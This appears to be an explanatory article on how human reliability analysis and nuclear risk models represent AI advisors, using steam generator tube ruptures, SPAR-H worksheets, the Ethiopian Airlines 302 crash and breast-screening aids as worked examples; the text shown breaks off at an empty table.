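# AI Advisors in Human Reliability Analysis: Interface Condition or Separate Agent

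## What does human reliability analysis estimate, and where does an AI advisor enter it?

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for identifying the mistakes people could make in a safety-critical system and estimating how probable each one is. It is used mainly in nuclear power, though the petroleum industry has its own version and NASA suggests it for designing spacecraft. Boring's *Human Reliability Analysis in Cognitive Engineering and System Design* traces the practice to military studies of the 1960s. The first widely available guidance came with a 1975 safety study of US reactors, and the first systematic method, the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction, followed in 1983. Dozens of methods now exist, and most follow the same three phases: identify the possible errors, place them in a model of the whole plant, and estimate the probability of each.

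For most of that history, operators worked with gauges, alarms, written procedures and colleagues, and now they are beginning to work with AI. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, writes that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power in the same sentence, and that even regulators now embrace the technology. *NuHF Claw* (2026), for example, proposes an AI agent that supports operators as they work through procedures in digital control rooms. An AI advisor gives operators a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommendation, but does not itself act on the plant. Anyone who estimates operator error in a control room with an advisor has to decide how to represent the advisor in the model.

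### The accident: a ruptured steam generator tube

A pressurised water reactor keeps two bodies of water apart. Primary water runs through the core at high pressure, picks up heat and some radioactivity, then flows through thousands of thin tubes inside a steam generator. Secondary water outside the tubes boils into steam that drives the turbine. A plant usually has two to four steam generators. When a tube breaks, primary water pours into the secondary side of that generator, whose steam line leads out of the containment building.

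*Steam Generator Tube Failures* (MacDonald, Shah and colleagues, 1996) reports about one spontaneous tube rupture every two years over the preceding two decades. Ruptures make up a small part of the core damage frequency that risk models calculate, but they matter more than that share suggests because radioactive material is likely to bypass the containment. MacDonald and colleagues add that operators have not always found the resulting plant behaviour easy to control.

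The crew has to do two things, in order.

1. Diagnose the rupture. The usual signs are radiation alarms on the secondary side, an abnormal water level in one steam generator, and a falling level in the pressurizer, the tank that holds the primary side at pressure. A falling pressurizer level alone could also mean an ordinary leak inside the containment, which needs a different response. A crew that settles on the wrong explanation follows the wrong procedure, or reaches the right one late, while the damaged generator fills with radioactive water.
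2. Isolate the right generator. The crew shuts the valves that carry steam out of the damaged generator and feedwater into it, then cools and depressurises the primary side until the leak dies away. If nobody isolates it, the pressure in that generator can rise until a relief valve opens and vents radioactive steam outdoors. If the crew isolates a healthy generator by mistake, the leak goes on and the plant has lost a good way of removing heat.

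The time available varies a lot. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes the scenarios from two large simulator studies. In a plain rupture leaking 500 gallons (about 1,900 litres) a minute, the designers estimated that crews had two to three hours to isolate the generator and keep the relief valve shut. When the rupture followed a total loss of feedwater, crews had about 40 minutes. In a third variant, a steam line broke at the same moment as the rupture, and the secondary radiation indications failed without the crew knowing.

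### How a risk model joins equipment and people

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often such an accident would happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the steps in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016). The analyst picks the outcome to avoid, usually damage to the reactor core, then lists the initiating events that could lead to it and estimates how often each happens. For each event, the analyst traces every combination of failures that ends in core damage. The frequency of core damage is the sum of the frequencies of all those combinations.

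Analysts model accidents with event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from the initiating event and runs through the safety functions the plant needs, branching at each one into success or failure. For the tube rupture, the first branch point could be isolating the damaged generator and the second could be cooling and depressurising the primary side in time. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. A fault tree shows how the function at a single branch point can fail, working down through AND and OR logic to individual causes. Isolation fails if the steam valve sticks open or if the crew does not isolate the generator, so an OR gate joins the hardware failure to the human one. Analysts divide a fault tree until they reach events for which they have failure data, as the NRC's *Fault tree* definition specifies. Reaching such events is easy for valves and pumps but much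 harder for a new kind of software.

The human entry in the tree is a human failure event. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines this as a basic event in which human inaction or an inappropriate action causes a component, system or function to fail or become unavailable. A slip that an operator notices and corrects in time does not count. The NRC divides these events into errors of omission, which are failures to do a required task, and errors of commission, which are doing the task wrongly or doing something extraneous. Never isolating the ruptured generator is an error of omission, while isolating a healthy one is an error of commission, the sort of error a confident wrong recommendation could produce.

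The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that the human failure event occurs when the situation demands the action. Some invented numbers show what it does in the model. Suppose tube ruptures occur 0.003 times per reactor-year, the steam valve fails to close with probability 0.001, and the crew fails to isolate the right generator with probability 0.01. The isolation fork then fails with probability of about 0.011. Suppose also that the crew fails to cool and depressurise in time with probability 0.02, and that losing both functions leads to core damage. The sequence has a frequency of

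0.003 × 0.011 × 0.02 ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year.

Crew error accounts for most of that 0.011. Doubling the isolation HEP to 0.02 nearly doubles the frequency of the whole sequence, and halving the HEP nearly halves the frequency. Accepting a claim that an advisor halves the HEP would therefore reduce the calculated risk almost proportionally.

### Where the number for a human error comes from

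Tube ruptures are too rare for analysts to measure how often crews fail, so most methods start from a nominal HEP, a default error rate for that kind of task, and adjust it for the conditions of the case. These conditions are called performance-shaping factors (PSFs) or, in some methods, performance-influencing factors. In the common scheme that Boring describes, each PSF is a multiplier on the nominal HEP. If the nominal HEP is 0.01, for example, a multiplier of 0.5 for good procedures gives an HEP of 0.005, and a multiplier of 5 for poor procedures gives 0.05.

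SPAR-H, a method that NRC analysts use, has eight PSFs:

- available time
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- ergonomics and the human-machine interface
- fitness for duty
- work processes

It quantifies diagnosis and action separately and adds the two results. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its own risk analysts, defines diagnosis broadly, from interpreting a confusing plant state to deciding which procedure to use, so few human failure events involve no diagnosis. The handbook also warns analysts against adjusting two PSFs for one underlying cause. For example, if poor procedures also make a task more complex, adjusting for both procedures and complexity would count the same problem twice.

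HEPs for actions after an initiating event typically fall between 0.1 and 10⁻⁴. The handbook recommends a floor of 10⁻⁵ for any single human failure event, partly because rare mechanisms that analysts normally ignore start to dominate at such low values. Another reason is that operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes.

Simulators can test these estimates, but only roughly. In the International HRA Empirical Study, whose first report the NRC published, fourteen crews of three licensed operators worked through simulated tube ruptures at a laboratory in Halden, Norway, while separate teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. Fourteen crews is a large sample for a simulator study but too small to measure a probability of one in a thousand. When no crew fails, the data are consistent with HEPs spanning about three orders of magnitude and rule out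 little except values above 0.1. The study's designers used the data to check the methods and did not offer the resulting figures for use in a PRA.

*Challenges for Human Reliability Analysis in New Nuclear Power Plant Designs* (Bye, Julius and Boring, 2022) reports that, in the comparison's variant with failed radiation indications, the analysts who had not followed the crew's procedures step by step missed the correct HEP. One team judged the procedures adequate because they were industry standard, and so did not see that the steps would probably delay the crew in reaching the tube-rupture procedure. A PSF rating can only be as good as the analyst's understanding of what the operators will do, including when the rating concerns an advisor.

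### Why one human error makes the next more likely

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.02 in the example above assumed that the two human failures were independent, but such failures often are not. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another more likely. The NRC's handbook attributes it to the operators' mindset, because a crew that misunderstands the event can carry that misunderstanding from one action to the next. A crew that mistakes a tube rupture for an ordinary leak inside the containment will not isolate the damaged generator, and will probably also be slow to cool and depressurise.

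Suppose a crew that has failed to isolate the generator has a 0.5 probability of failing the second task, instead of 0.02. The frequency of the sequence rises from 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, roughly 23 times higher, although neither task is harder on its own. HRA methods therefore assign a level of dependence between tasks and raise the later HEP to match.

The handbook lists things that can break a wrong mindset: enough time to forget, a change of location, different people, and new cues that make the operators think again. Misleading feedback and several actions that rely on the same diagnosis can create dependence. An AI advisor could break a wrong mindset by giving the crew a new cue, or create dependence by giving every member the same wrong diagnosis.

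### What makes an advisor different from an alarm

A display shows a measurement, such as the water level in generator B, and the crew interprets it. An alarm adds a small piece of interpretation by signaling that a value has crossed a limit an engineer set in advance. Automation acts on the plant, as when a protection system shuts the reactor down. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines the level of automation as the amount of control or authority that an AI system has over a task. An advisor has no control or authority over the valves, but it influences the people who do.

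An advisor gives the crew a conclusion. In the tube-rupture case, it takes in the plant's readings, ranks the possible diagnoses, and recommends which steam generator to isolate. It can rank the wrong accident first, or correctly diagnose a rupture but name the wrong generator. A wrong conclusion harms the plant only if the crew acts on it or loses time over it. A crew would most want help in the variant with failed radiation indications, but an advisor that depends on the same sensors would lose the same evidence.

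The borders are not sharp. Bye sketches several places for AI in the control loop, the set of functions (human operators included) that directly influence the plant in real time. One use is filtering the flood of alarms that follows a disturbance, which is more than a display feature because the filter determines what the crew sees first. Others are diagnosis aids, partly or fully automated procedures, and an autonomous system that bypasses the control room. According to a review that Bye and colleagues quote, automation in older control rooms mostly gathered information and carried out actions, whereas newer systems may take over some of the information processing and decision-making that operators used to do. An advisor contributes to these two functions, which also make up most of what HRA calls diagnosis.

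### Four ways to put the advisor in the model

Bye asks whether analysts can apply traditional HRA methods to the human part and analyse the AI part by itself, or whether they should analyse the team as one system. Bye leans towards keeping the existing methods that start from the human. Analysts have four representations to choose from.

The interface-condition representation does not change the model's structure. The analyst treats the advisor as a feature of the control room, like a clearer screen or a better procedure, and expresses its whole effect through one or more PSFs. Failure to isolate the ruptured generator still has a single HEP, higher or lower than before.

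In the separate-event representation, wrong advice is an event in the model with its own probability. The crew then has two HEPs for the same task, one for right advice and one for wrong advice. The overall probability of failure is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case arises.

An analyst can also treat the advisor as another member of the crew, which is the crew-member representation. The analyst then gives the advisor its own tasks, ways of failing at them, and some degree of dependence on the humans around it. HRA already treats people this way, for instance when an analyst gives credit for a second operator who checks the first one's work.

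The joint-system representation treats the operator and advisor as a single system. The analyst assesses how often the pair isolates the right generator in time, without giving either a separate failure probability. Bye and colleagues argue similarly that new control-room technology in general is too closely tied to how crews use it for analysts to assess the two separately.

The separate-event, crew-member and joint-system models all treat the advisor as more than a working condition. If the rupture is in generator A and the advisor names generator B, the interface-condition model has no event for this mistake and can include any resulting harm only in the value of a PSF. The separate-event model represents the mistake as a branch of the tree, the crew-member model as a teammate's error, and the joint-system model as one of the ways the pair can fail.

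## How is an advisor folded into performance-shaping factors?

To treat an advisor as a working condition, an analyst leaves the human failure event alone and changes one or more of its PSF ratings. SPAR-H is a convenient method to try this on, because the whole calculation fits on a worksheet. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, break the calculation into five steps:

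1. Decide whether the event involves diagnosis, action or both.
2. Rate the eight PSFs.
3. Calculate the HEP.
4. Adjust the HEP if the failure depends on an earlier one.
5. Check the HEP against a minimum value.

The nominal HEPs and multipliers used here come from the worksheets in NUREG/CR-6883, the NRC's 2005 report on the method.

### From ratings to a probability

The nominal HEP is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action figure covers slips in pressing a button or turning a dial, such as operating the wrong valve switch, but not the reasoning that led to the action. Whaley and colleagues therefore want the estimate to include both parts unless the PRA already models diagnosis as a separate event. An advisor mostly affects the diagnosis part, which accounts for ten-elevenths of the nominal total of 0.011.

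For each PSF, the analyst asks whether there is enough information to judge it and whether it drives performance in this event. If either answer is no, the multiplier is 1. A rating of "insufficient information" therefore has the same effect as "nominal", so an advisor that nobody has tried with real crews leaves the HEP the same as if there were no advisor.

With several bad ratings, multiplying the nominal HEP by the PSFs can give a result above 1, which no probability can be. SPAR-H has a correction for this:

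HEP = (NHEP × C) / (NHEP × (C − 1) + 1)

Here NHEP is the nominal HEP and C is the product of the multipliers. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by C and converts the result back to a probability, whereas the simple method multiplies the probability directly. If the interface is misleading (a multiplier of 50) and the procedures are poor (5), simple multiplication gives a diagnosis HEP of 0.01 × 250 = 2.5, while the corrected value is about 0.72.

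Analysts can disagree about when to apply the correction. Under the 2005 worksheets, it applies when three or more PSFs are negative, whereas Whaley and colleagues apply it when the HEP would otherwise exceed 1. With high stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and a poor interface (10), the diagnosis HEP is 0.4 without the correction and 0.29 with it.

The advisor fits most obviously under the PSF for ergonomics and the human-machine interface, which explicitly includes the adequacy of computer software. This PSF has four levels, each with a multiplier that is the same for diagnosis and action.

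| Interface level | Multiplier | Typical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or misleading | 50 | Instruments are inaccurate or have failed, or the information is not available anywhere |
| Poor | 10 | The design gets in the way, for example through bad labels or a clumsy computer interface |
| Nominal | 1 | The design supports correct performance without making it easier than usual |
| Good | 0.5 | The design gives operators what they need in a way that leaves fewer openings for error |

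### The tube rupture, with a good advisor and a misleading one

Suppose the crew faces a steam generator tube rupture and every PSF except the interface is nominal. Whaley and colleagues associate plant instrumentation with diagnosis and plant controls with action, so the advisor changes only the diagnosis part. The other numbers are the same as in the earlier example.

| Advisor | Diagnosis HEP | Action HEP | Total HEP | Sequence frequency per reactor-year |
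|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Good interface | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Misleading interface | 0.5 | 0.001 | about 0.5 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The best possible rating reduces the sequence frequency by a little over 40%, while the worst multiplies it by about 42. This asymmetry is sensibly cautious for a control panel, but it also limits the credit an advisor can receive. Even if an advisor cut diagnosis errors tenfold, the interface PSF would allow at most a twofold reduction.

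It's also not clear that an advisor naming the wrong generator belongs at the misleading level, which Whaley and colleagues wrote for instruments and indications that have failed or gone wrong. Two analysts could rate the same failure differently. If the gauges beside the advisor are right, the crew still has the information it needs, so one analyst could defend a rating of "poor", which gives a diagnosis HEP of 0.1. Another could choose "misleading", which gives 0.5, because the advisor is the most prominent indication in the room.

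A more basic difficulty is that analysts rate the control room before any accident happens, when they don't know what the advisor will recommend. A well-tested advisor that is usually right will look like a good interface, so the analyst will enter 0.006, and 0.5 will never appear in the model. The two totals describe different accidents, but the event takes only one HEP. An analyst could average them, but the model would then no longer show the rarer accident separately.

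The dependence step offers a partial remedy. Whaley and colleagues point out that analysts can represent some dependence by giving several human failure events the same PSF adjustment, as they would for poor training that affects every task. An analyst who thinks the advisor could mislead the crew throughout the accident can downgrade the interface rating for both isolating the generator and cooling the plant. If the analyst has rated the advisor as good, though, applying the same adjustment to both events lowers the calculated risk twice.

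### Four existing factors, or a new one

In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) consider which performance-shaping factors could cover an AI system. An analyst could rate the AI under the interface factor, since the definitions in both SPAR-H and the petroleum industry's Petro-HRA include software. An analyst could also rate it under task complexity, or under training, by asking whether operators know enough to handle it. If people came to regard the AI more as a person than as software, it could go under teamwork, which Petro-HRA rates as a separate factor. Skogstad and colleagues thought this possibility sounded like science fiction.

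In SPAR-H the choice changes the answer considerably. SPAR-H has no teamwork PSF, but its work-processes PSF includes crew dynamics and is the nearest equivalent. These are the extreme multipliers for diagnosis, leaving aside the ratings that amount to certain failure:

| Factor that carries the advisor | Best multiplier | Worst multiplier | Range of diagnosis HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 0.5 | 50 | 0.005 to 0.5 |
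| Complexity | 0.1 | 5 | 0.001 to 0.05 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 | 10 | 0.005 to 0.1 |
| Work processes | 0.8 | 2 | 0.008 to 0.02 |

The same excellent advisor is therefore credited with anything from a 20% improvement to a tenfold one, depending on which row the analyst picks. For the same terrible advisor, the results differ by a factor of 25 between rows.

An advisor that announces a tube rupture does not by itself justify the best complexity level, "obvious diagnosis", though analysts who want to show a large benefit may be tempted to award it. Whaley and colleagues say the usual reason for awarding that level is that confirming information reaches the operator, which the advisor seems to provide. But they also require a simple situation with a single event, clear indications, and operators who have met the event before, at least in training. The variant with failed radiation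 indications does not meet the requirement for clear indications.

A new advisor could lower a crew's training rating. Whaley and colleagues count experience with the systems involved in the task, and they treat less than roughly six months as "low," though not as a firm rule. A veteran crew with a month-old advisor might therefore deserve either a nominal or a low rating. Skogstad and colleagues add that if the AI keeps learning, operators have to keep relearning it, so an HEP calculated at installation may not describe the system a year later.

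An analyst could also credit the same advisor several times. Suppose the analyst cites the advisor to rate the interface "good" (0.5) and complexity "obvious" (0.1), and then credits "extra time" (0.1) because the crew reaches a diagnosis sooner. The diagnosis HEP falls from 0.01 to 0.00005. This double-counts one influence across three PSFs, and the floor of 10⁻⁵ would not prevent it because the result is still five times higher than the floor.

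Skogstad and colleagues' main caveat, which applies to every row of the table, is that the people who set these multipliers did not have AI systems in mind. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (Baweja, Coles and colleagues, 2023) reports that SPAR-H's developers calibrated its nominal error rates against THERP, the 1983 method, and a related method, and chose the multipliers from a literature review. A factor of 50 for misleading instruments may be about right for a stuck gauge, but with an AI advisor it could be too high for a crew that checks every recommendation, or too low for one that has stopped checking. Skogstad and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is old, since analysts have applied THERP's numbers to new industries and newer control rooms for decades. They think anyone who keeps using conventional methods would do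 better to create new task types and factors for AI. Someone would then have to find the data to set their values.

### Where IDHEAS-ECA would put the advisor

The NRC's newer family of methods is structured differently. *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, from 2021, sets out a general framework, and analysts use a version called IDHEAS-ECA to assess events and plant conditions. IDHEAS-ECA sorts its 20 performance-influencing factors into four groups: environment and situation, system, personnel, and task.

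As Baweja and colleagues explain, three of the 20 have a special role. Information availability and reliability, task complexity, and scenario familiarity are base factors, and a problem with one of them replaces the nominal error rate with a higher base HEP. The other 17 are modifiers, each with a weight. For each way in which the crew's thinking or action can fail, the calculation is

HEP = [1 − (1 − B₁)(1 − B₂)(1 − B₃)] × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] / Re

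where the Bs are base HEPs, the Ws are modifier weights and Re is a factor for recovery, meaning the chance that someone catches the error in time.

An analyst would probably rate the advisor under two factors. How clearly it presents its conclusion falls under the human-system interface, a modifier, while whether the conclusion is right seems closer to information reliability, a base factor. This improves on SPAR-H, where one rating has to cover both. But the analyst still has to set the reliability rating in advance, so a usually reliable advisor raises the same difficulty as before.

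As an invented example, suppose unreliable information gives a base HEP of 0.01, complexity gives 0.02, and two modifiers have weights of 2 and 3. The first bracket is then 0.0298. IDHEAS-ECA adds the modifiers' effects, which gives a multiplier of 4 and an HEP of about 0.12 before recovery. Multiplying the weights, as SPAR-H does, would give a multiplier of 6 and an HEP of about 0.18.

The evidence does not settle whether the effects of performance-shaping factors should be added or multiplied. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers of HRA methods, most of whom said their formula was a matter of historical convention. The published work that tests the question favours adding. But most of the developers also believed that factors influence one another, and Baweja and colleagues think multiplication might suit that better. They recommend experiments that vary three factors at a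 time. A new factor for AI would have the same problem, since an analyst would need to know how it combines with stress or poor training. The NRC lists the combined effect of several factors among the areas of IDHEAS-G that need more research, along with the treatment of errors of commission, such as isolating a healthy generator on bad advice.

### The case for keeping the advisor in the conditions

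The most practical reason to choose this representation, despite these problems, is that the risk model stays as it is. A plant with hundreds of human failure events can add an advisor by revising ratings, without rebuilding the trees. A reviewer who knows SPAR-H can check the revised worksheet line by line.

The interface-condition model also needs less data: one multiplier, rather than the three probabilities in the separate-event representation. A simulator study could in principle measure that multiplier directly. If crews fail 20 times in 200 trials without the advisor and 10 times in 200 trials with it, the multiplier is 0.5, which already includes any harm from wrong advice during those trials. Analysts don't have to define what counts as wrong advice or guess how operators would respond to it. For a narrow advisor whose mistakes are obvious and harmless, modeling the advice as a separate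 event would add work and barely change the result.

New digital systems and automation can create failure modes that HRA has to take into account, but Bye doubts that AI adds any beyond those of automation. Bye argues that the human's role in relation to the technology matters more than how engineers implement it. A crew has to judge whether to accept a diagnosis from a language model, just as it does with one from a rule-based program from the 1990s. Bye would therefore keep the existing HRA methods, since most modern ones start from the human.

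This is a strong argument for keeping HRA methods, but a weaker one for treating the advisor as an interface condition, because an analyst can start from the human and still give the crew one HEP for right advice and another for wrong advice. Bye's own caveats point towards making that distinction. Operators can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right, which Bye calls miscalibrated trust, so an advisor's quality does not by itself determine how well the crew will use it. Bye also separates conventional machine learning from large language models. Engineers can to some extent validate a machine-learning model to give the same output for the same input and then treat it much like ordinary software, but Bye does not think they can fully trust a language model in that way. A fixed interface rating fits the validated model better, because that model will behave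 the same way next time.

### A test case: Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

*Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, a July 2026 study by Jafarli and Al-Douri, shows how much a careful analysis can do while treating the machine as one of the conditions the crew worked under. It applies Phoenix, an HRA method, to the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX on March 10, 2019. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when it detected too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS was automation, not an advisor, but the case is useful because a machine acted on false information and the crew had to work out what was going on.

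Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor failed. It read 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3, and MCAS used only the left one. The false reading set off a warning that shakes the control column and corrupted the captain's display. MCAS then pushed the nose down twice. The crew cut the electrical power to the trim system, as the checklist required, which stopped MCAS. But the autothrottle was still on, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft went into a dive they could not recover from. Their training had not covered MCAS.

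Jafarli and Al-Douri begin with a crew response tree, a flowchart with a branch for each thing the crew had to do. There are five:

- hold the control column
- disengage the autopilot
- disengage the autothrottle
- cut power to the electric trim
- trim the stabiliser by hand

Under each branch, a fault tree leads to crew failure modes such as misunderstanding the checklist or acting too late. The analysis identifies eight human failure events, with thirteen occurrences of seven failure modes. Nine occurrences concern taking action, three making decisions and one gathering information.

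The human error probabilities (HEPs) come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that connects the failure modes to psychological mechanisms and then to performance-influencing factors. For example, the base probability that a pilot holds the control column incorrectly is 0.00029, and high stress with degraded attention raises it to 0.0008. The highest HEP is for trimming by hand, a task the crew failed, and the lowest are for two tasks they completed. This agreement is reassuring but is a weak test, since Jafarli and Al-Douri chose the ratings with the accident report in front of them. The base probabilities and multipliers also come from earlier work on the method, not from flight data.

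Jafarli and Al-Douri assign no failure modes to the cockpit equipment. They group the controls, screens and sensors under the human-system interface factor and leave out separate factors for the availability and quality of tools. They therefore treat the faulty sensor and the software that relied on it, MCAS, as context for thirteen human failures. This is defensible for explaining the crash. Skogstad and colleagues note that including AI is much easier in a retrospective analysis, because the analyst already knows how every system behaved. Here MCAS had misfired, so there was no need to estimate the probability that it would.

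An analyst who wants to predict the next accident needs to know how likely a misfire is. Suppose engineers had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and do nothing when they disagreed. The crew's human error probabilities, given a misfire, would not change, because the misfire would be just as confusing and the trim wheel just as hard to turn. The benefit would come from misfires becoming rarer, which an analysis with only crew failure modes cannot represent. The analyst could improve the interface rating, but that would lower the estimated probability of errors the change did nothing to prevent.

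Jafarli and Al-Douri acknowledge the gap and call for analysts to define failure modes for AI systems, estimate the probability of AI errors, and combine both with HRA so that one analysis covers the human and the machine.

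## How is wrong advice modelled as a failure event of its own?

The separate-event representation adds a branch point to the event tree for the ruptured steam generator tube, just before the crew isolates the generator. On one branch the advisor names the right accident and the right generator, and on the other it doesn't. If w is the probability that the advice is wrong, h_r the HEP when it is right and h_w the HEP when it is wrong, then

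HEP = (1 − w)·h_r + w·h_w

The equation is exact as long as every recommendation counts as either right or wrong. It holds no matter how strongly the advisor influences the crew, because h_r and h_w already include that influence. Writing it as h_r + w·(h_w − h_r) separates the failures that would remain with perfect advice from the extra failures that come with wrong advice.

Modelling wrong advice as a separate event lets the analysis use both SPAR-H diagnosis HEPs, 0.005 with a good interface and 0.5 with a misleading one. If the advice is wrong in one tube rupture out of 100, the HEP is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00995. SPAR-H gives 0.01 for a crew with no advisor, so a 1% error rate cancels almost all of the advisor's benefit.

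Each term calls for different evidence:

- **w** is the share of wrong advice in the accident that the human failure event belongs to. An advisor's accuracy over all its uses won't do, because it could be right about thousands of routine disturbances and still fail in the rare rupture with dead radiation indications.
- **h_r** comes from watching crews who receive right advice. An ordinary simulator trial of a good advisor supplies plenty of these cases.
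- **h_w** comes from watching crews who receive wrong advice. A good advisor seldom produces any, so experimenters have to plant it, and crews who suspect a plant may be more careful than usual.

The equation omits h_0, the HEP with no advisor, but the analyst needs it to judge whether the plant is better off with the advisor. The extra branch also lets the analyst assign higher HEPs to a misled crew's later actions that rely on the same advice.

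### The aid as an independent checker

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the equation outside nuclear power, to breast cancer screening. A computer aid marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. They considered only patients who have cancer, so a failure is always a missed cancer. Readers' failure probabilities are higher than HRA analysts are used to, and may be well over 10%.

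They began with a model that followed the aid's instructions for use. The reader is supposed to examine the films alone, then look at the marks and examine anything new with equal care. Detection fails only if the reader and the aid both overlook the cancer. After that, the reader alone classifies what either of them found. Let m be the probability that the aid misses the feature, a the probability that the reader overlooks it, and c the probability that the reader sees it and misjudges it. Then

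P(missed cancer) = m·a + (1 − m·a)·c

This "parallel detection" model is attractive because each probability could be estimated from separate data, including the abundant records of readers working without an aid. With invented values of 0.1 for m, 0.2 for a and 0.1 for c, the reader would miss 28% of cancers alone and about 12% with the aid.

Strigini and colleagues rejected this model because they could not defend its assumptions. Some films are hard for both the reader and the aid, so the aid tends to miss the cancers that the reader misses, and multiplying m by a understates the chance that both do. Readers may also work differently when they know an aid will check the film. They may not detect and classify features as separate steps, so nobody can observe where one ends and the other begins. A reader may also judge a feature differently depending on who noticed it. Nothing in a clinic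 forces readers to look at the films unaided first, even though the aid's instructions emphatically discourage using it as a diagnostic system.

Their replacement is the "sequential" model, in which the reader receives the film and the marks together and decides. It makes no assumption about how the marks affect the reader, and its formula is the equation above. However, data on unaided readers no longer help, because someone has to measure h_r and h_w with people who are using the aid.

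### Easy cases, difficult cases and misleading averages

The values of w, h_r and h_w differ between films, so Strigini and colleagues apply the equation separately to each class of similar cases, then add the results, weighting each class by how often it occurs. These frequencies make up the demand profile. The profile in a trial usually differs from the one in practice because cancers are rare in screening (under 1% of patients), and researchers add extra cancer cases to finish the trial in a reasonable time.

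For each class x they define an importance index, t(x) = h_w − h_r, which measures how far the reader's success depends on the aid's. If t is 1, the reader is right exactly when the aid is right. If t is 0, the reader does equally well either way. Their example has two classes, with invented values whose size they consider realistic:

| Class of case | Share in trial | Share in the field | w | h_r | h_w | t | Probability of a missed cancer |
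|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.605 |

Overall, readers using the aid miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in the field. The difference comes entirely from the mix of cases, since the readers and the aid are the same in both settings.

If the designers could make the aid ten times less likely to miss a cancer, but only for one class of cases, the easy cases would seem the obvious choice because they make up 90% of the work. The last column and last row in the table below are calculated from the same numbers.

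| Aid | Missed cancers, trial | Missed cancers, field | Aid's own failure rate, field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 | 0.104 |
| Ten times better on easy cases | 0.233 | 0.187 | 0.047 |
| Ten times better on difficult cases | 0.198 | 0.171 | 0.067 |
| Perfect | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0 |

Improving the easy cases more than halves the aid's failure rate but barely helps patients. Improving the difficult cases helps patients about eight times as much, although the aid then scores lower on an accuracy test than it would if the easy cases had been improved. Each class contributes p·w·t to the failures linked to the aid, where p is its share of cases. In the field, this is 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.0025 for easy cases and 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.0205 for difficult ones. On an easy film, the reader usually finds the cancer whatever the aid does. The bottom row is a minimum, which designers can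 lower only by changing how readers perform when the aid is right.

Multiplying averages hides all of this. Strigini and colleagues rewrite the total as

HEP = E[h_r] + E[w]·E[t] + cov(w, t)

where E means the average over the demand profile, and the covariance is positive when the aid fails most on the cases where its failure does the most damage. In the field example, the average w is 0.104 and the average t is 0.086, so an analyst who multiplied them would expect wrong advice to add 0.009 to the failure probability. It actually adds 0.023, and the missing 0.014 is the covariance.

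Pooling all the wrong-advice cases from the trial into one h_w doesn't solve the problem. In this example the pooled h_w is 0.61 in the trial and 0.46 in the field, because a larger share of the aid's failures in the trial are on difficult films. Combining the pooled trial values with the correct field value of w predicts 0.22 missed cancers, but the true figure is 0.189. An analyst who measured h_w on a mixture of plain tube ruptures and ruptures with failed indications would have the same problem applying it to a plant.

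The index t does not show what the aid adds to unaided performance, because a reader given wrong advice may not do as well as one given none. A class of cases may also have a high t without reader and aid influencing each other, if it mixes cases on which both succeed with cases on which both fail. And t may change if the aid improves, since readers could come to trust it and look less carefully. Strigini and colleagues think this may matter little in screening, where cancers and the aid's misses are both so rare that readers might never notice the improvement. They trust the model's predictions for small changes and much less for large ones.

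### A diagnosis aid for the control room

*An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system* (Lee, Kim and Seong, 2008) includes wrong advice in HRA for a nuclear control room. The advisory system combines four aids: digital indicators, a fault diagnosis system that lists possible faults and their causes, a computerised procedure, and a validation system that warns the operator about unsuitable actions.

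Their event tree has four steps, and the operator succeeds only by getting all of them right: read the indicators, assess the situation, select the operation, and carry it out. The fault diagnosis system adds branches to the assessment step. Its result may be right or wrong, and the operator's own assessment may be right or wrong. Where they disagree, two recovery probabilities settle the outcome:

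- **q** is the probability that an operator with a correct assessment keeps it against wrong advice.
- **r** is the probability that an operator with a wrong assessment corrects it after right advice.

When both are right the assessment succeeds, and when both are wrong it fails.

They tested the model on a tube rupture in which all the pressuriser pressure sensors fail from a common cause. The reactor then doesn't trip (shut down) automatically, and safety injection doesn't start. The operator has to recognise the rupture, trip the reactor by hand and isolate the damaged generator. A Bayesian network links four possible plant states, fifteen indicators and the operator's steps, with reading and action errors from the THERP handbook. These are the probabilities that a skilled operator fails to trip the reactor:

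| Aids in use | Aid 99.9% reliable | Aid 99% reliable | Aid 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
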